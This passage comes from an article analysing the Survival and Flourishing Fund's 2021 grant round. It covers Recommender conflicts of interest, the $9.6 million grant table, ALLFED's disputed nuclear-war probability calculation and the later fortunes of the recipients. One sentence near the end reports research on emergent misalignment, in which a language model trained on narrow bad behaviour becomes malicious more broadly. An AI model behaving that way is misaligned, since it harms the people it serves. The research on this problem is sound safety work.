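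Habryka, another of the six, led Lightcone. It still received $880,000, with $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation. Under the rule, Habryka couldn't have directed any of that money. If only he and Mowshowitz stood aside, four possible backers remained. In the earlier model, going from six judges to four lowers a good project's chance of finding a backer from 88% to 76%, so a charity with well-connected staff can still have a good chance despite recusals.

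The previous round had more connections of this kind. LessWrong received $1,055,000 while Habryka was a Recommender, and AI Impacts, a research group led by another Recommender, Katja Grace, received $303,000. Tallinn also gave $898,000 for Critch's research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch wasn't one of the four Recommenders whose names SFF published.

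SFF didn't say in its announcement of those grants how it had handled any of these conflicts. Larks, recalling an earlier round, mentioned policies on disclosure and conflicts of interest but didn't describe them. A recusal rule for Recommenders would cover Habryka and Grace, but it might not cover Critch, whose influence came from helping to design and run the process.

Tallinn was free to support Critch without asking anyone, so the grant isn't evidence that Critch abused his position. But a place on the S-Process list suggests that independent people judged his work worth funding. SFF could have made that more convincing by explaining who evaluated the application and what part, if any, Critch played.

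### Remedies and later rounds

Mowshowitz wanted the process to give some weight to how many Recommenders supported a charity. He proposed starting with the charities that most of them would fund even if no one else did. This would give weight to broad support, but one Recommender could still spend the remaining money on something the others opposed.

He had also looked for a mathematical way to count opposition, and found that every version gave people terrible incentives. If one person's −10 could cancel another's +10, an opponent could enter −1,000 and get a veto. A formula also wouldn't help when a project's critics weren't in the same round.

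In 2024 a charity still mainly needed one Recommender who strongly supported it. SFF had added the simulated Recommender that averages everyone's curves, and Mowshowitz noted that all of his evaluations now mattered as a result, even for charities he would never fund himself. An opponent's low score could lower the average and slightly reduce a charity's funding, but it couldn't change how much a supporter wanted to give.

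The round also had more potential champions, with six Recommenders on the main track and three on each of the two specialised tracks. If all 12 judged independently with the same 10% error rate, at least one would mistake a harmful project for a good one 72% of the time. The real risk was probably lower, because Mowshowitz found many more good applications than in 2021 and couldn't afford to fund everything he liked. With such strong competition, a Recommender's mild approval usually wouldn't be enough to get a project funded.

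Most applicants also had to get at least $10,000 from the Speculators first. Granted AI, a grants database, lists a Speculation Grant as a requirement for every applicant in 2026. Mowshowitz thought this filter greatly improved the average quality. It adds a kind of second opinion, but a project can still get through with one supporter at each stage, even if everyone else dislikes it.

The specialised tracks made discussion a weaker safeguard. Mowshowitz, on the freedom track, could discuss applications with only two other Recommenders. SFF asked him to give extra weight to freedom without ignoring everything else. He ranked applications with a strong freedom argument higher and otherwise supported the causes he thought best, even if they had little to do with freedom.

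## Where the $9.6 million went, and why

The 2021 round led to 19 grants to 17 recipients, worth $9,609,000 in all. Tallinn gave $8,859,000 of that, or 92%. The Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 and McCaleb $250,000, each to a recipient that Tallinn also supported.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Tallinn | $1,417,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
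| Center on Long-Term Risk | Tallinn | $1,218,000 | Effective Altruism Foundation |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Tallinn | $979,000 | Players Philanthropy Fund |
| Alpenglow Group | Tallinn | $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Casey and Family Foundation | $500,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Tallinn | $380,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
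| EA Infrastructure Fund | Tallinn | $699,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism USA |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Tallinn | $591,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Ought | Tallinn | $542,000 | Ought |
| New Science Research | Tallinn | $500,000 | New Science Research |
| BERI–CHAI Collaboration | McCaleb | $250,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| BERI–CHAI Collaboration | Tallinn | $248,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
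| AI Objectives Institute | Tallinn | $485,000 | Foresight Institute |
| Topos Institute | Tallinn | $450,000 | Topos Institute |
| AI Safety Camp | Tallinn | $130,000 | Rethink Charity |
| Emergent Ventures India | Tallinn | $115,000 | Mercatus Center |
| European Biostasis Foundation | Tallinn | $103,000 | European Biostasis Foundation |
| Modeling Cooperation | Tallinn | $83,000 | Convergence Analysis |
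| Research on AI & International Relations | Tallinn | $34,000 | Convergence Analysis |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that some of these grants might fall through if they proved too difficult to arrange, and that it might add others later, so the final payments may differ slightly from the list.

Half the recipients got $500,000 or more, and the top four received 47% of the money. Every grant was for general support, so recipients could decide how to spend it. The groups below are therefore based on each recipient's main line of work, with the whole grant counted in one group.

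| Main work | Recipients | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Centre for the Governance of AI, Ought, BERI–CHAI, AI Objectives Institute, Topos, AI Safety Camp, Modeling Cooperation, Research on AI & International Relations | $2,813,000 | 29% |
| Worst-case outcomes, largely from AI | Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | 13% |
| EA regranting | Long-Term Future Fund, EA Infrastructure Fund | $2,116,000 | 22% |
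| Policy on extreme risks; websites and offices for people working on them | Alpenglow, Lightcone | $1,765,000 | 18% |
| Other causes | ALLFED, New Science, Emergent Ventures India, European Biostasis Foundation | $1,697,000 | 18% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Topos does mathematical research that reaches well beyond AI, and moving it elsewhere would cut the first group to about $2.4 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to prevent suffering on a vast scale, but it mostly studies how AI could cause such suffering, so it could fairly be counted under AI, which would bring the AI total to $4.0 million. Even that is probably too low, since the Long-Term Future Fund passed some of its money on to AI projects.

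The last group covers food supplies after a disaster, new ways of organising science, grants to talented people in India, and cryopreservation, which means storing people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Only the first is directly connected to human survival.

### Whether most of it went to effective altruism

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money went to organisations that openly branded themselves as part of effective altruism (EA). He mentioned this because some of his readers distrusted the movement. He wasn't an effective altruist, and he worried that EA was becoming political and biased towards insiders. However, he thought SFF had carried out its version of the approach unusually well.

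Whether he was right about the money depends on what counts as a brand. The EA Infrastructure Fund is the only recipient with "EA" in its own name, and it got 7% of the total. Five recipients received their grants through a charity with "Effective Altruism" in its name. Together they got $4,810,000, or 50.1% of the total, about $5,500 more than half.

That second count includes Alpenglow and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had EA hosts but no EA label. Without them, the share falls to 35%. Counting all five plus Lightcone, whose websites and offices served much the same community, brings it to 59%. Mowshowitz's claim fairly describes the social world the money went to, but it is only barely true of the recipients' branding.

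### Too much money for the applicants

Mowshowitz thought the round had too much money for the applicants it attracted, so selection was nearly pass or fail. Each charity competed mainly with the option of holding the money, rather than with all the other charities as it would when money is scarce.

Suppose a Recommender uses straight-line curves and values one charity's first dollar at 10 and another's at 5. If the best alternative use of a dollar is worth only 1, the first charity gets 90% of what it could usefully spend and the second gets 80%, although the Recommender thinks one is twice as good as the other. A charity with a first-dollar value below 1 gets nothing. If money is scarce enough that a dollar elsewhere is worth 4, the same two charities get 60% and 20%.

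Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research organisation on forecasting and estimation, replied that a few billion dollars is small for problems of this size. Mowshowitz had already partly conceded this, accepting that someone with ten times the money could do things the movement couldn't yet do, even if each dollar achieved less.

The two views are compatible. A few billion dollars can be far too little to protect the world from AI or pandemics and still be more than existing charities know how to spend. Mowshowitz's complaint was more relevant to the round because SFF could only choose among the organisations that applied. Gooen's view is a better guide to what donors should do next, which might be to fund larger, less efficient projects that nobody had yet proposed.

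The supposed surplus also made Mowshowitz very hostile to charities that wanted money to persuade other people to donate. If billions were already available, he couldn't see why raising more should be the best use of them, and he suspected these applicants of seeking money and power. One commenter defended the general strategy of getting rich first and doing good later, arguing that Elon Musk might not have found backers for SpaceX or Tesla if he hadn't started with Zip2 and PayPal.

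Mowshowitz answered that Musk's early companies had created something people valued. He thought most people who could build a company like that would do more good by building it than by joining a charity. He also expected new donors' money to attract people who were good at extracting it, and thought donors who had spent years pursuing wealth would have lost sight of what they wanted it for. The commenter did agree with him that effective altruists had too little idea of what was useful, and wanted more work on that question before anyone raised more money.

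### Reasons for particular grants

SFF published amounts without reasons, so most explanations of individual grants come from Mowshowitz or from the circumstances.

The Topos Institute, which got $450,000, applied late, so at least one Recommender must have chosen to read its application anyway. Emergent Ventures India, which makes small, quick grants to promising people, applied because a Recommender invited it. Recommenders could invite applicants, and Mowshowitz later mentioned having recruited some in 2021. An invitation didn't guarantee a grant, but it was an early sign that a Recommender was interested.

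Ought received $542,000 after Mowshowitz dropped his initial view that the charity would do harm. Other Recommenders may have liked it all along, and his change of mind mattered mainly because he stopped arguing against it. The AI Objectives Institute received $485,000 even though he never stopped objecting to it.

Alpenglow, now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised the UK government on extreme risks. The $885,000 it received fits Mowshowitz's remark that the process favoured familiar kinds of plan, and advising governments was one of the most familiar. A Recommender with only a few hours can check whether officials are listening to a think tank much more easily than whether a new piece of mathematics will ever matter.

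The two regranting funds could assess many small grants, which SFF's six busy Recommenders could not have done themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, made small grants to individuals. Over its lifetime it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. At that average, SFF's $1,417,000 would pay for 33 grants, each of which somebody at the fund would have looked at.

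Regranting has a drawback, though, since the Recommender has to trust a second group of judges whose choices nobody can see in advance. In this case the two groups overlapped. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, so the conflict-of-interest rule should have kept him from directing money to it.

### ALLFED and the risk of nuclear war

ALLFED studies how to feed people after a disaster that destroys most of the world's harvest, such as a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun for years. It received $979,000, the third-largest total, but Mowshowitz believed it had lost a substantial amount of funding by standing by a faulty calculation.

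The calculation concerned the annual probability of nuclear war. The more likely a war is, the more good ALLFED's preparations can be expected to do. According to Mowshowitz, ALLFED had averaged a range of probabilities from a survey. That average can be reasonable for the first year, but each year without a war is evidence for the lower figures, so the estimate for later years should fall. Someone had told ALLFED this, but it hadn't changed its estimate.

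Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Mowshowitz's account, gave an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk of war is 20% a year and a 50% chance that it is 1% a year. Over ten years:

- if the annual risk is 20%, the chance of war is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%;
- if it is 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%;
- the average of the two is 49% (Finnveden's comment says 45%).

The mistaken method averages first, which gives 10.5% a year, and then compounds that figure to get 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or 67%. This is too high because it treats every year as a fresh draw from the same uncertainty. If ten years pass peacefully, the chance that the world has the 20% risk drops from 50% to about 11%, and the estimate for the eleventh year from 10.5% to 3%.

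ALLFED co-founder David Denkenberger denied that the organization had made a mistake and said that smart people disagreed about the question. He pointed to a study ALLFED had been citing that used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to happen for a disaster to occur. The study was probably *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which modelled how the US or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its weapons in response.

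Denkenberger mainly argued that the study had already accounted for the years of peace. Two of the steps on the way to war had no known cases: a warning moving up from a Threat Assessment Conference to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders deciding to launch after a mistaken warning had got that far. For each step, the study started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updated on the record. If something has never happened in *n* chances, this method puts the probability that it happens next time at 1/(*n* + 2). Eight false alarms without a launch, for example, would give a 10% chance of a launch at the ninth. Lowering the final estimate again because no accidental war had happened would count the same evidence twice.

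He agreed that anyone who starts with a high estimate should revise it downwards, and said one of his co-authors had done so in a separate model and got a similar result. He added that the fault tree covered only mistaken retaliation between the US and Russia. It left out deliberate attacks, wars started by an accidental detonation, and wars involving China, which could also produce enough smoke for a nuclear winter.

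This is a good answer to the charge that ALLFED had ignored the past, but it doesn't address Finnveden's point about the future. Even an estimate that makes perfect use of the historical record leaves some uncertainty about the true annual risk, so compounding the average over many years will overstate the danger. The other routes to war may justify a higher estimate, but they don't justify compounding an average.

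The mistake matters more when the possible risks are further apart. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the correct ten-year figure is 9.5%, and compounding the average gives 9.6%. The error looks large with Finnveden's numbers because one of his two possibilities is 20 times the other. That may be why Mowshowitz still found plenty of impact when he redid ALLFED's calculation. A correction followed after SFF had settled the grant.

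### What became of the largest recipients

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that many other funders now support AI safety and that the fund's managers have other work they consider more valuable. The most exciting grants also tended to create legal trouble for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. About $0.9 million of the remaining money will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other long-term projects.

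Much of that $2.8 million will pass through Lightcone Commons, the funding platform Habryka started, which runs on the S-Process. Lightcone, another large recipient in 2021, has gone from applying for S-Process money to distributing it. In its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, it said it expected $15–25 million for the first round, with $10 million from Tallinn if other funders matched it. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid a conflict of interest, but one reader pointed out that in such a small field, the people choosing the grants will still know many of the recipients.

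The Center on Long-Term Risk became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* (2026). A funding shortfall left it with a much smaller budget in 2023. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes another difficult year, in which its executive director stepped down in January and one of the two people who replaced him left in August. Its researchers nevertheless contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious more generally. They also led work on a simple way to prevent this. For 2026 the charity hoped to raise $400,000, about a third of what it got from SFF's 2021 round.

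ALLFED has had a harder time. It reported in its 2025 highlights that a large cut in SFF's funding had forced it to halve its budget and shrink its team. That autumn it received the biggest matching offer in its history, which was for $20,000, about 2% of the 2021 grant. It still produced a lot of research that year, including a study finding that planting different crops in different places could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Mowshowitz had worried in 2021 that a charity with one large grant might struggle to replace it. ALLFED's trouble came four years later, after further support from SFF, but it shows the risk of relying on one source for so much of a charity's income.

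The two policy groups seem to be doing well. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) calls 2025 its most productive research year so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among its outside reviewers.

### From too few good applicants to too many

In 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz saw few great opportunities and thought there was too much money. When he served as a Recommender again in 2024, he no longer thought so, and found "an embarrassment of riches". There were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and almost every charity wanted to expand. Some wanted more than a single Recommender had to give. METR, for example, was heading toward a budget larger than SFF's. He preferred to give such charities a small sum as an endorsement and save the rest for those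 that other donors would find harder to understand.

He had also become less willing to hold money back for better opportunities. He was comfortable doing so in 2021, but by 2024 he urged donors to spend far more aggressively, because he expected that very powerful AI might arrive soon and that governments would decide much of their approach to it before long. He gave low priority to recruitment and other indirect work, partly because it takes years to produce results.

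He had partly caused the change in the applications by telling charities in 2021 to ask for a lot of money and to tell a story that was easy to follow. Many now did both. He went through the requests again to favour modest ones. New software helped by letting him give a charity's first $100,000 a very high value and everything after that almost none. He guessed that asking for more was still slightly worthwhile on average, but it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

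The shortage may be shifting from money back to organisations. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it predicted that people enriched by AI would soon give away far more money than the field could use, citing an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in additional philanthropy. It argued that the field would then be short of organisations, much as Mowshowitz had found in 2021. The new fund plans to keep most grants below $150,000 and use them to help people start the organisations that larger donors will later need.
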